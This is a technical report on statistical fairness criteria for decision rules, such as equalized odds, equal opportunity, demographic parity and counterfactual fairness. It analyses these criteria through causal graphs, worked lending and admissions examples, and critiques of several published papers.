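Suppose that Y has no descendants in the causal graph. Lending data usually have this form, because people repay or default after the lender has recorded their features. Under faithfulness, equalized odds then implies that D is independent of A. The proof uses the fact that equalized odds is an independence given Y as a whole, and so has a counterpart in d-separation.

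1. Equalized odds means that D is independent of A given Y. By faithfulness, conditioning on Y must leave no path between A and D open, since an open path would make them dependent.
2. Suppose that some path between A and D is open when nothing is conditioned on. Such a path contains no collider.
3. Y cannot lie on this path. No arrow leaves Y, so on any path that passes through Y both neighbouring arrows point into it, which makes Y a collider.
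4. Conditioning on Y can block a path only at Y itself. The path in step 2 does not contain Y, so it stays open, which contradicts step 1.
5. Hence no path between A and D is open when nothing is conditioned on. A and D are d-separated, and D is independent of A.

Conditioning on Y also opens paths that collide at Y, which makes equalized odds much more demanding. Suppose one open path joins A to Y, another joins D to Y, and both end with an arrow into Y. Together they form a path from A to D with a collider at Y. Conditioning on Y opens this path, so equalized odds fails.

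If the two paths share a variable before they reach Y, let W be the first variable on the path from A that also lies on the path from D. A joined path then runs from A to W along the first path and from W to D along the second. If W is not a collider on the joined path, that path is open without conditioning on anything, which step 5 rules out. If W is a collider, the path from A enters W by an arrow. Since the path from A has no colliders, it must follow the arrows forward from W to Y. Y is therefore a descendant of W, so conditioning on Y opens the joined path at W.

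Equalized odds therefore requires either that A be unrelated to Y, meaning the groups have the same base rate, or that D be unrelated to Y, meaning the decision carries no information about the outcome. The reduction is valid, but its premise is rarely true. If two groups repay at different rates and the lender's decisions have any predictive value, equalized odds cannot hold in any faithful graph in which the outcome comes last.

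The perfect classifier violates faithfulness, so it is not a counterexample even though it satisfies equalized odds at any base rates. If credit rating completely determines repayment and the lender approves everyone with a good rating, the path A → X → D is open. But D equals Y, so D does not vary once Y is known, and faithfulness fails even though no effects cancel.

This exception matters for good classifiers as well as perfect ones. Take the features-first graph and make the credit rating more reliable, leaving 70% and 40% of the groups with good ratings:

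| Repayment rate with a good rating, with a poor rating | True positive rates | Approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20% | 90.3%, 72.7% | 70%, 40% |
| 95%, 5% | 97.8%, 92.7% | 70%, 40% |
| 99%, 1% | 99.6%, 98.5% | 70%, 40% |

In the last row the false positive rates are also within two points, at 2.3% and 0.7%. An auditor with a few hundred cases could easily conclude that equalized odds holds, even though the approval rates differ by 30 points. Exact equalized odds implies independence under the assumptions of the proof, but approval rates can still differ widely when the error rates are only nearly equal.

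### The converse

The converse requires the decision and the outcome to be *jointly* independent of A, so that every combination of D and Y is equally common in each group:

P(D, Y | A) = P(D, Y)

Summing P(D, Y | A) = P(D, Y) over the values of Y gives P(D | A) = P(D), which is demographic parity. Summing over D instead gives P(Y | A) = P(Y), so base rates are equal. Dividing the joint probability by the base rate gives P(D | Y, A) = P(D | Y), which is equalized odds and therefore includes equal opportunity. The only other requirement is that each value of Y has positive probability. The argument doesn't need a causal graph or the faithfulness assumption.

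These steps use the graphoid axioms, general rules about conditional independence that *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) lists in an appendix. "Decomposition" is the rule that independence from a pair of variables implies independence from each one, and "weak union" is the rule that it also implies independence from either one given the other. "Contraction" is the converse rule that if A is independent of Y, and independent of D given Y, then A is independent of D and Y jointly. Equalized odds and joint independence are therefore the same condition when base rates are equal.

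Equal opportunity can fail even if D and Y are each independent of A. Suppose that half of each group would repay, and a lender approves all the repayers and no defaulters in Group 1, but all the defaulters and no repayers in Group 2. Approval rates and base rates are 50% in both groups, but the true positive rates are 100% and 0%. Being in Group 1 rather than Group 2 raises a repayer's chance of approval and lowers a defaulter's, and the two effects average to zero.

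### The approval gap

For a yes-or-no outcome, algebra confirms the result without a graph. Let TPR and FPR be the true and false positive rates, which equalized odds makes the same in both groups, and let p₁ and p₂ be the base rates. The approval rate in each group is a weighted average of the two error-table rates, so the gap is

[TPR × p₁ + FPR × (1 − p₁)] − [TPR × p₂ + FPR × (1 − p₂)] = (TPR − FPR) × (p₁ − p₂)

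In the outcome-first graph, this is (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.12, the difference between 56% and 44%. The product is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR = FPR, in which case the lender approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, no better than choosing at random. The graphical proof has the same two cases, but the formula also covers outcomes that have descendants and does not assume faithfulness.

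Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, derive the same product and interpret it geometrically. They plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate, with both groups approved at the same rate q. The possible combinations for a group with base rate p lie on a straight line with slope 1 − 1/p. If two groups have different base rates, their lines cross only where the true and false positive rates both equal q, which is a point on the diagonal for random guessing.

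In their example, a bank preselects mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom would. If the bank selects 70% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters in both groups, it selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. To satisfy both criteria at a selection rate of 30%, it would have to select 30% of repayers and 30% of defaulters, as a lottery would.

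The result depends on there being only two outcomes, a restriction that Mitchell and colleagues state when they report it. Suppose that borrowers can default, repay in part or repay in full, and that the lender approves 20%, 50% and 80% of these classes in both groups. Group 1 has 30% defaulters, 40% partial repayers and 30% full repayers, while Group 2 has 10%, 80% and 10%. The lender approves half of each group, so demographic parity and equalized odds both hold, even though the groups have different outcome distributions and the decisions are informative about repayment. The approval rates match only because the effects of the differences in outcomes cancel exactly. Assuming faithfulness rules out such a cancellation, but when there are only two outcomes, the algebra rules it out without that assumption.

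### Why equal opportunity alone is looser

The proof above does not apply to equal opportunity, because it assumes d-separation given Y, which covers both values of the outcome, while equal opportunity covers only the positive one. The proof's conclusion also does not hold under equal opportunity. In the opening lender example, repayment comes last in the causal order and the true positive rates are equal, but the approval rates differ.

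Equal opportunity and demographic parity can also both hold when base rates differ, whereas equalized odds and demographic parity can both hold in that case only if the decisions are uninformative. For example, if the base rates are 60% and 40%, the true positive rate is 80% in both groups, and the false positive rates are 10% and one third, then 52% of each group receives a positive decision.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
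|---|---|---|
| Approved repayers | 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the group | 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of the group |
| Approved defaulters | 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% of the group | ⅓ × 0.6 = 20% of the group |
| Approval rate | 52% | 52% |

Such a combination exists for any true positive rate and any pair of base rates, because the lender can always approve enough of Group 2's defaulters to match Group 1's approval rate. Even a lender that approves every repayer in both groups, and no defaulter in Group 1, can match Group 1's approval rate of 60% by approving a third of Group 2's defaulters. If the lender identifies repayers better than chance, the false positive rate must be higher in the group with the lower base rate. In an example from Bargh and colleagues, their bank selects 70% of repayers and 30% of all applicants in both groups, but 10% of the experienced defaulters and about 26% of the young ones.

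Whoever learns only that the true positive rates are equal therefore cannot tell whether the approval rates are equal, and cannot infer anything about the paths from A to D. There is one important case in which equal opportunity by itself does imply independence. Suppose that people who receive the same decision repay at the same rate in every group, a condition called predictive parity. Bayes' rule then gives, for each group,

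TPR ÷ (1 − TPR) = (approval rate ÷ denial rate) × P(Y = 1 | D = 1) ÷ P(Y = 1 | D = 0)

If both the approved and the denied include repayers, the last ratio is a fixed positive number, so the groups have equal true positive rates exactly when they have equal approval rates. The features-first graph satisfies the condition because its decision is the same as the credit rating, and the rating blocks the path from A to Y. The last ratio in that graph is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. In Group 1, the odds of approval are 70 to 30. Multiplying by 4 gives a repayer odds of 28 to 3, a probability of 90.3%. In Group 2, the odds of approval are 40 to 60, so a repayer's odds are 8 to 3, a probability of 72.7%.

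The strongest mathematical support for the causal reading comes from a graph where group membership affects repayment only through one yes-or-no feature, and the lender follows that feature. Equal opportunity is then equivalent to demographic parity, without assuming faithfulness. The equivalence ends when the lender uses a finer score or sets thresholds by group, because predictive parity then generally fails.

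### The critique by Baer and colleagues

Baer and colleagues take the difficulty of satisfying equalized odds, which they call separation, as a reason to abandon it. They ask which single features a lender could use in the lending graph from the opening, hair colour ← A → credit rating → Y ← interest rate.

As the opening showed, lenders that base decisions on the credit rating or the interest rate have unequal true positive rates, so they fail equalized odds. A lender that bases decisions on hair colour also fails it, because conditioning on repayment does not block the path from hair colour back to A.

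Equalized odds thus rejects the suspicious, relevant and innocuous features alike. Extracting a component of these features would not help, since any informative component has the same paths. A rule can satisfy the criterion only by using group membership to cancel the dependence. Baer and colleagues construct such a rule for normally distributed credit ratings.

Demographic parity does distinguish among the features. Hair colour violates it, while the interest rate and a credit rating measured relative to the average of the applicant's own group both satisfy it. Baer and colleagues point out that the meaning of this adjustment to the rating depends on the causal graph. If the rating accurately predicts repayment in every group, the adjustment is a special measure in favour of the group with lower ratings. If the rating is racially biased, and only the part of it unrelated to race affects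 repayment, the adjustment removes the bias without reducing accuracy.

Their second graph shows equalized odds at its best. An advertiser wants to show a programming job to programmers and can see whether a user has visited pinterest.com or stackexchange.com:

visited Pinterest ← gender → is a programmer → visited Stack Exchange

Here Y indicates whether the user is a programmer. Visits to Pinterest depend on gender alone, so equalized odds rules out using them, just as it rules out using hair colour. Visits to Stack Exchange depend on gender only through occupation, so equalized odds permits using them. Demographic parity forbids using either feature, because neither contains any information about occupation that is unrelated to gender. This is the outcome-first graph, in which equalized odds separates acceptable from unacceptable evidence more sensibly than demographic parity does.

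However, Baer and colleagues think the example is unrealistic. An advertiser usually records who clicks, not who is a programmer, and being a programmer is a hidden cause of both the click and the browsing history. Conditioning on the click therefore does not block the path from gender through occupation to visits to Stack Exchange.

The size of the failure depends on how closely clicks follow occupation. Suppose that 60% of the men and 40% of the women in the audience are programmers, that 80% of programmers and 20% of others visit Stack Exchange, and that 50% of programmers and 10% of others would click on the advertisement. An advertiser who shows it to Stack Exchange visitors satisfies equalized odds with respect to occupation. But the advertisement reaches about 73% of the men who would click and 66% of the women who would. The rates differ because non-programmers, who are less likely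 to visit Stack Exchange, make up a larger share of the women who would click than of the men.

The same reasoning applies whenever features precede the outcome and chance also affects it. Two people with identical prospects can have different outcomes, so the outcome does not fully capture the information in the features, and conditioning on it does not remove their dependence on A. Baer and colleagues conclude that separation is "a fundamentally unhelpful fairness criterion" and not one side of a subjective trade-off.

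Their argument shows only that, when the outcome comes last, a rule based on features alone will not exactly satisfy equalized odds unless base rates are equal or the rule is uninformative. Hardt and colleagues did not expect lenders to satisfy the criterion without trying, and their incentive argument depends on the effort it takes. A criterion that most rules fail can still be a useful standard if how far they miss it is informative. The interest rate example is more damaging, because the lender fails by 20 points while using a feature that has nothing to do with the group. The failure is in the true positive rates, so it also counts against equal opportunity.

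### Parity given the signal

As a replacement, Baer and colleagues propose comparing people with equal prospects rather than equal outcomes. They model the outcome as the result of a signal θ and independent noise. For a yes-or-no outcome, the signal is the true probability of repayment given everything known about the applicant, θ = P(Y = 1 | A, X). A decision satisfies *parity by signal* if D is independent of A given θ, so applicants with the same chance of repaying have the same chance of approval in every group.

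When chance affects repayment, the best attainable prediction is θ, so θ replaces the perfect classifier that Hardt and colleagues treated as the ideal. A lender that reports θ automatically satisfies parity by signal but generally violates equalized odds.

The numbers in the lending graph from the opening show how the two differ. The chance of repayment is 80% with a good rating and a low interest rate, 60% with a good rating and a high rate, 40% with a poor rating and a low rate, and 0% with a poor rating and a high rate. Each combination has a different θ, so θ reveals both features.

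| Lender approves people who have | Parity by signal | True positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| a good credit rating | holds | 93%, 47% |
| a low interest rate | holds | 60%, 80% |
| hair that is not dark | fails | 80%, 20% |

Among applicants with the same chance of repaying, 80% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2 do not have dark hair, so the last lender approves the two groups at different rates. Only this lender violates parity by signal, although all three violate equal opportunity.

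The result for the interest rate depends partly on the numbers. If a good rating with a high interest rate gave the same chance of repayment as a poor rating with a low one, θ would no longer determine which combination an applicant had. Conditioning on θ would then work like conditioning on a collider, and the lender that follows the interest rate would also fail parity by signal.

Baer and colleagues admit that nobody knows θ in practice. They suggest replacing it with another prediction S that one believes to be more accurate than the decision D, and testing whether D is independent of A given S. They interpret a statistical test of police searches this way. The test estimates the probability that a person carries contraband and checks whether officers search members of some racial groups when that probability is lower than it is for others they search. The substitution makes the criterion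 usable, but people who disagree about the causal model are likely to disagree about S too, and equal opportunity was meant to avoid that disagreement.

Parity by signal also allows any difference in θ between the groups. In the features-first graph, a lender can satisfy it while giving loans to 70% of one group and 40% of the other, regardless of why fewer members of Group 2 have good ratings. A lender that sets separate thresholds to equalise true positive rates will typically violate parity by signal, because two applicants with the same chance of repaying can fall on different sides of their groups' thresholds.

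### Impossibility arguments drawn from graphs

Saravanakumar (2020), in *The Impossibility Theorem of Machine Fairness*, uses graphs to argue that a classifier can satisfy at most one of demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. He assumes that A is correlated with the true outcome and the true outcome with the prediction, and draws an open path for each association. The variable in the middle determines which criterion holds.

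| Structure | Criterion that holds |
|---|---|
| Y is a collider between A and D | Demographic parity |
| Y is the middle of a chain or fork between A and D | Equalized odds |
| D is the middle of a chain or fork between A and Y | Predictive parity |

The paper's third section swaps the definitions of equalized odds and predictive parity. It defines equalized odds as "Y independent of A given the prediction" and predictive parity as "the prediction independent of A given Y". The fourth section, which contains the argument, uses the correct definitions, so the error does not affect the conclusion. It can still mislead anyone who takes the formulas from the third section, because the structure that satisfies one criterion violates the other.

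The table is consistent with the proof when no arrow leaves the outcome Y. Y can be the middle of a chain or fork only if an arrow leaves it. If none does, and both of Saravanakumar's assumptions hold, equalized odds is unattainable in a faithful graph.

The argument does not fully prove impossibility, because it infers dependence from open paths without stating the faithfulness assumption this requires. A perfect classifier meets the argument's two stated assumptions, yet satisfies both equalized odds and predictive parity. When the outcome is binary, this omission does not matter for demographic parity and equalized odds, because the approval-gap formula rules out that pair without assuming faithfulness.

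Salimi and colleagues give a short algebraic proof that equalized odds and predictive parity together imply equal base rates, and they state the result for any probability distribution. The perfect classifier is a counterexample to that statement as well. The proof requires every combination of decision and outcome to occur. They do state this condition for "intersection", the graphoid rule from which the result follows. Mitchell and colleagues state the exception when they report the same result for scores.

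None of these results applies to equal opportunity alone. The lender that approves 52% of each group satisfies both equal opportunity and demographic parity. Equal opportunity is also compatible with an equal share of repayers among approved applicants, which many authors call predictive parity. With base rates of 60% and 40%, a true positive rate of 80% and false positive rates of 30% and 13.3%, 80% of approved applicants repay in each group. Among rejected applicants, however, 30% would have repaid in Group 1 and 13.3% in Group 2.

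### Conditioning on features instead of the outcome

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* contains a two-by-two matrix that resembles the four graphs but conditions on the features. The matrix is part of a method for auditing rankings whose inner workings the auditor cannot see. The auditor tests whether the ranking is independent of A and whether it is independent of A given X, then infers a causal structure from the two results. For this inference, the auditor assumes that the features affect the ranking, that the ranking does not affect the features, and that A has no causes. In the table below, D stands for both the ranking and a yes-or-no decision.

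| D and A overall | D and A after conditioning | Structure when conditioning on X | Example when conditioning on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | A unrelated to X and D | No link |
| Dependent | Independent | A → X → D | Outcome first |
| Dependent | Dependent | A → D | Features first |
| Independent | Dependent | "Causally impossible" | Collider |

The last row shows why results about X do not carry over to Y. Conditioning on X can create a dependence only if X is a collider between A and D, or a descendant of one, which would require the decision to affect features that existed before it. The outcome comes after the features and can easily be a collider, so the combination that the matrix excludes for X is common for Y.

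Even for X, the exclusion depends on faithfulness, which is not among the three listed assumptions. Suppose 70% of Group 1 and 40% of Group 2 have good credit ratings. A lender with a quota approves everyone with a good rating, plus half of the people in Group 2 with poor ratings, so that it approves 70% of each group. Its decisions are independent of A overall, but among people with poor ratings it approves nobody in Group 1 and half of Group 2. This lender falls in the cell that was supposed to be impossible, and enforcing demographic parity with separate thresholds tends to lead to the same cell. In the thesis's experiments, the cell was empty for every test except one that had already behaved erratically. But those experiments included no quotas, because they generated rankings by mixing a score based on features with a score based on group membership.

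### The assumptions

The inference from equal true positive rates to independence of D from A, for an outcome that comes last, requires all of the following:

1. **Equal false positive rates.** The proof starts from equalized odds. Equal opportunity suffices by itself only in special cases, such as when predictive parity also holds.
2. **No arrow out of the outcome.** If the classifier uses a consequence of Y, equalized odds can hold while approval rates differ, as in the outcome-first graph.
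3. **A complete graph.** It must include every common cause of its variables, hidden ones too, and it must represent any selection of people into the data.
4. **Faithfulness.** This excludes decision rules tuned to cancel the influence of A, and it excludes perfect prediction.

Together, these assumptions also imply that either base rates are equal or the decision is unrelated to the outcome. If the outcome is binary and base rates are known to be equal, the second, third and fourth assumptions are unnecessary, because equalized odds then implies independence by the approval-gap formula.

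Conversely, independence of D from A implies equal opportunity only if D and Y are jointly independent of A and each value of Y has positive probability.

Moving from independence to the absence of an open path between A and D requires faithfulness once more.

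## Defining equal opportunity as no arrow from the sensitive attribute to the decision

The derivations so far used error rates to draw conclusions about the causal graph, but Wang and colleagues start from the graph. Their criterion of "equal opportunities" requires that changing only an applicant's sensitive attribute leave the decision unchanged. They prove that this holds exactly when no arrow runs from that attribute to the decision, so the causal reading is correct under their definition. But the definition doesn't involve the true outcome, so the proof doesn't establish anything about equal true positive rates. This report calls their criterion the *no-arrow criterion* to distinguish it from equal opportunity in the usual sense.

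### The counterfactual definition

The running example is a university that wants to automate admissions by fitting a model to a committee's past decisions. The committee may have preferred men, and men may have had better access to test preparation. The causal graph therefore has three arrows: sex → test score, sex → admission and test score → admission. The paper's letters clash with the ones used so far:

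| Quantity | Wang and colleagues | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive attribute (sex) | S | A |
| Other attributes (test score) | A | X |
| The committee's past decision | Y | H |
| The algorithm's decision | Ŷ | D |

In the paper, Y is the committee's decision. The student's later performance, which is the true outcome, does not appear in the graph.

Y(s, a) denotes the decision an applicant would receive if we set their sex to s and their test score to a. In the paper's notation, a decision satisfies the criterion if, for all s, s′ and a,

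Y(s, a) | {S = s, A = a} has the same distribution as Y(s′, a) | {S = s, A = a}

In the notation used here, with a for the group and x for the features, this becomes

P(D(a, x) = 1 | A = a, X = x) = P(D(a′, x) = 1 | A = a, X = x)

The left side is an applicant's actual chance of admission, and the right side is the chance the same applicant would have with the other sex and the same score.

### Proof of the lemma

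For an algorithm's decision, the graph has the arrows A → X, X → D and possibly A → D. By the lemma, the criterion holds if and only if the arrow A → D is absent.

1. Once we set the group to a and the features to x, only chance is left to vary D(a, x). If that chance factor is independent of A and X, then so is D(a, x).
2. We can therefore drop the conditioning from both sides of the definition, which leaves P(D(a, x) = 1) = P(D(a′, x) = 1).
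3. This holds for every pair of groups, so the probability of a favourable decision is a function of x alone. The decision does not respond to A at fixed X, which is what the absence of an arrow means.
4. Conversely, if there is no arrow, D(a, x) and D(a′, x) are the same variable, and the two sides of the definition are equal.

The first step assumes that the graph includes everything related to A or X that affects the decision. An algorithm that uses only A and X and draws its own random numbers meets this assumption by construction. A human committee may violate it if, for example, it also interviews applicants. If the impressions it forms are related to sex, the chance factor is no longer independent.

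The third step assumes that an arrow always changes the probability of the decision. Suppose a lender tosses a fair coin for each applicant and approves members of Group 1 on heads and members of Group 2 on tails. Everyone has a 50% chance of approval, so the criterion holds, yet the lender would have made the opposite decision about every applicant had they belonged to the other group. The lemma needs no further faithfulness assumption to rule out effects cancelling along different paths, because it concerns only one arrow.

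*Counterfactual Fairness Through Transforming Data Orthogonal to Bias* (Chen and Zhu, 2024) restates the lemma and cites the 2019 paper for its proof. Its method changes the features as little as possible while making them uncorrelated with the sensitive variables, then trains a model on the result. The paper uses the lemma to explain why such models score close to zero on a measure of violations of the no-arrow criterion. This application is doubtful because the lemma applies only if the transformed features are the ones held fixed. The method subtracts a multiple of the sensitive variable from the data, so if we hold a person's original features fixed and change the sensitive variable, the transformed features change and the decision can change with them.

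### Averaging over groups, or deleting the column

The simplest way to remove the arrow is to fit the model without A. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call this fairness through unawareness. Wang and colleagues propose a different repair. They first fit an ordinary model f(a, x) to the past decisions, using the sensitive attribute. For a new applicant with features x, they then average the model's predictions over the groups, weighting each group by its share of the population:

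f_EO(x) = Σₐ f(a, x) P(A = a)

In the simulated data, the fitted model gives a woman with a test score of 85 a 67% chance of admission and a man with the same score 84%. The averaged predictor gives both 77%.

A lending example shows how averaging differs from deletion. As in the features-first graph, 70 of 100 people in Group 1 and 40 of 100 in Group 2 have good credit ratings. Suppose a biased lender approved 90% of people with good ratings and 30% of those with poor ratings in Group 1, compared with 70% and 10% in Group 2.

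| | Good rating | Poor rating | Approval rates, Group 1 and Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past lender | 90%, 70% | 30%, 10% | 72%, 34% |
| Average over groups | 80% | 20% | 62%, 44% |
| Delete the column | 82.7% | 16.7% | 62.9%, 43.1% |

Within each group, a good rating raised the chance of approval by 60 percentage points, and the averaged predictor keeps that difference. In a model without the group column, the difference grows to 66 points. Of the 110 people with good ratings, 70 belong to Group 1, so the 66 points include part of the lender's preference for Group 1. Averaging requires data on both groups at every value of the features, because otherwise f(a, x) cannot be estimated for the missing combination.

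Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem that, of all predictors that satisfy the no-arrow criterion, the averaged one is closest to the fitted model. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, averaged over applicants. From this they conclude that averaging is more accurate than deletion.

The proof has a gap. At each value of the features, it weights the groups by their overall shares, P(A), although in the paper's own graph the sensitive attribute affects the features. The right weights are P(A | X), and with them the closest predictor is

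Σₐ f(a, x) P(A = a | X = x)

This is the past approval rate among people with features x, which is what an ideal model fitted without A would predict. In the lending example, the average divergence from the past lender is 0.031 for deletion and 0.034 for averaging. The theorem holds if group and features are independent, but then the two predictors are the same. The better argument for averaging is that it preserves the causal effect of the features on past decisions and discards that of the group.

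### A different criterion under the same name

The no-arrow criterion compares people with the same features, whereas equal opportunity compares people with the same outcome. If there is no arrow from the sensitive attribute A to the decision D, conditioning on the features X blocks the path A → X → D, so D is independent of A given X. A can still influence D through X to any extent.

In the features-first graph, A → X → Y, the lender that follows the credit rating (D = X) satisfies the no-arrow criterion because it doesn't use the group, but its true positive rates of 90.3% and 72.7% violate equal opportunity. The lender that equalised true positive rates with thresholds of 650 for Group 1 and 600 for Group 2 would turn down a Group 1 applicant with a score of 620 and approve an otherwise identical applicant from Group 2, so it violates the no-arrow criterion even though it satisfies equal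 opportunity.

The criterion is most persuasive when every feature is a qualification. If test scores measure only merit, two applicants with equal scores have an equal claim, and a committee that treats them differently because of their sex is discriminating in the plainest sense. Wang and colleagues have this case in mind when they describe an equal-opportunity decision as one based only on qualifications.

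But the mathematics does not distinguish qualifications from other features. In the lending graph with hair colour, a lender that approves everyone whose hair is not dark also satisfies the criterion, although hair colour has no effect on repayment. The criterion does not specify which features a decision-maker may legitimately use, so anyone who applies it must decide that first.

### Removing the indirect route as well

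Wang and colleagues have a second criterion for cases in which the features themselves reflect a disadvantage. They call it affirmative action. It changes the sensitive attribute and lets the features follow. If X(a′) denotes the features a person would have had in group a′, the criterion requires

P(D(a, X(a)) = 1 | A = a, X = x) = P(D(a′, X(a′)) = 1 | A = a, X = x)

This is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues had proposed two years earlier. They prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it is based only on variables that A does not affect, directly or indirectly.

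To build a predictor that satisfies the criterion, Wang and colleagues start from the averaged one and correct its inputs:

1. Estimate each group's average score, g(a).
2. For an applicant from group a with score x, calculate the residual x − g(a).
3. Add the residual to each group's average to obtain the score the applicant would have had in that group.
4. Apply the averaged predictor to each of these scores, and weight the results by the groups' shares.

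Suppose men average 60 points and women 50. A woman with 65 points is 15 above her group's average, so the procedure assigns her 75 points as a man. With equal numbers of men and women, her chance of admission is the mean of the averaged predictor's values at 65 and 75. A man with 75 points has the same chance. The decision now depends only on how far an applicant's score is above or below their group's average, much like the adjusted credit rating that Baer and colleagues considered.

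If no arrow enters A, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, because an attribute without causes can be associated with the decision only by affecting it. Even then, counterfactual fairness does not imply equal opportunity. The lender that approved whoever drew a low interest rate was counterfactually fair, but its true positive rates were unequal.

A decision usually cannot satisfy both of Wang and colleagues' criteria. Suppose X = A + U, where U is effort. A decision that depends only on effort is counterfactually fair. But since U = X − A, changing A at a fixed X changes the inferred effort and therefore the decision, which violates equal opportunity. Wang and colleagues' claim that no decision can satisfy both criteria is slightly too strong, because a lottery satisfies both.

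Deleting the sensitive attribute can cause the unfairness it is meant to prevent. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars therefore overcharges members of that race. If the insurer also uses race, it can work out how strongly a red car indicates aggressiveness in each group. In a linear model, predicting accidents from race and colour is equivalent to predicting them from aggressiveness, and is counterfactually fair. Whether an insurer may legally use race this way is a separate question.

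Wang and colleagues prove an optimality theorem for this predictor too, but it is weak. They show that the predictor admits the same overall share of applicants as the averaged predictor, which is useful when places are limited but would also be true of a lottery with the same number of places.

### Experiments on admissions, income, credit and recidivism

Wang and colleagues tested five predictors: the fitted model, their own two, deletion, and FairLearning. FairLearning, the method of Kusner and colleagues, predicts only from inferred background factors and from features that A does not affect. In simulated admissions data, Wang and colleagues varied the committee's preference for men and the size of men's advantage on the test. Averaging and deletion satisfied the no-arrow criterion throughout, and averaging was more accurate than deletion.

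They also used three public datasets: Adult (48,843 people, predicting an income above $50,000), German credit (1,000 people, predicting good or bad credit) and COMPAS (6,907 people, predicting a recidivism score). In the table, the direct gap is the average change in the predicted chance of the favourable result when a person moves from the disadvantaged to the advantaged group with their features fixed. The total gap is the average change when their features can change too. Both are in percentage points.

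| Predictor | Adult: direct gap | Total gap | Accuracy | German credit: direct gap | Total gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | 2.5 | 16.2 | 78.6% | −5.4 | −3.9 | 64.7% |
| Deletion | 0 | 14.8 | 77.3% | 0 | −2.0 | 63.4% |
| Averaging | 0 | 14.1 | 77.4% | 0 | 1.5 | 64.5% |
| FairLearning | −14.8 | 0 | 75.1% | −1.4 | 0 | 63.5% |
| Affirmative action | −9.1 | 0 | 77.1% | −1.3 | 0 | 64.3% |

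The no-arrow criterion may achieve little. In the Adult results, removing the arrow only reduced the gap from 16.2 to 14.1 points, because most of it arose through features such as education and marital status. Removing the rest lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, but it required favouring the disadvantaged group by 9.1 points among people with the same features.

On COMPAS, where a high score is unfavourable, the fitted model's predictions were 0.68 higher for the disadvantaged group with features held fixed and 1.05 higher in total. Averaging reduced the total gap to 0.37, and deletion reduced it to 0.53. Both methods predicted the recorded scores equally well.

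In these experiments, averaging was slightly more accurate than deletion, an advantage the corrected theorem does not predict in general. When Chen and Zhu repeated the comparison, averaging was more accurate on Adult (76.8% to 76.0%), but deletion was slightly more accurate on COMPAS (57.3% to 57.1%) and clearly more accurate on synthetic loan data (64.8% to 62.4%). Models fitted to limited data can depart from the ideal in either direction.

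Counterfactual fairness reduced accuracy more in the law school study by Kusner and colleagues, which predicted first-year grades from a survey covering 21,790 students. The typical prediction error was 0.873 with all features, 0.894 without race and sex, and 0.918 and 0.929 for the two counterfactually fair models. Accuracy is an awkward measure in all such comparisons when the recorded labels are biased, because a predictor that corrects a committee's preference for men, for example, must disagree with some of the committee's recorded decisions.

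### Can race change while everything else stays fixed?

Social scientists have long made the comparison behind the no-arrow criterion. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known experiment in which researchers randomly assigned Black- or white-sounding names to résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) quotes Pearl's similar test for employment discrimination, which is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee's race been different and everything else the same.

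Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this model of discrimination is wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to causal graphs. A causal graph assumes modularity, the property that each mechanism can be changed without disturbing the others. In Pearl's graph of admissions to Berkeley's graduate school, sex affects the choice of department, and both affect admission. To calculate the direct effect of sex, one holds the department fixed and changes the sex. This treats sex as a trait that people have independently of its social consequences. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed consequences are part of what sex is as a social status. If so, holding them fixed removes part of the thing whose effect one wants to measure.

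Mossé and colleagues give the example of changing an applicant's race from Black to white while keeping the name Jamal and the degree from Howard University. The name and the degree would then mean something different to an employer, so we would not have held them fixed in the relevant sense.

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) distinguishes changing the sensitive attribute A while holding the other features X fixed from changing A and adjusting X to match. It prefers the adjusted comparison if A is a social construct, which favours counterfactual fairness over the no-arrow criterion. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) goes further and doubts that even counterfactual fairness makes sense unless one reduces race to a biological attribute, a view it rejects as outdated.

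Kusner and colleagues defend the approach by treating a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. Randomising names, for instance, changes how an employer perceives an applicant's race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), however, question whether the effect of perceived race is the same as discriminatory treatment.

Mossé and colleagues instead model race as a high-level description of lower-level attributes, as "red" describes crimson and scarlet. A bird trained to peck at red objects pecks because the object is red, even though nobody can make an object red without giving it some particular shade. Similarly, nobody can change race without changing some of its lower-level attributes, but race can still be a cause. This model requires stating which attributes count as part of race, and people may disagree about that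 on moral as well as factual grounds.

In the most recent reply, *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) argues that "all else equal" picks out one well-defined effect among several. Suppose a prosecutor reads the files of a Black and a white person, both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The white arrestee is unusual there but still white, since racial categories rest on actual or presumed descent, not address. It is equally valid to compare arrestees in neighbourhoods typical of their groups. Leavitt shows that the same randomised experiment can estimate both effects. In data from a campaign experiment, Hispanic voters favoured a Hispanic candidate when traits associated with ethnicity varied with it, but showed no detectable preference when all else was equal.

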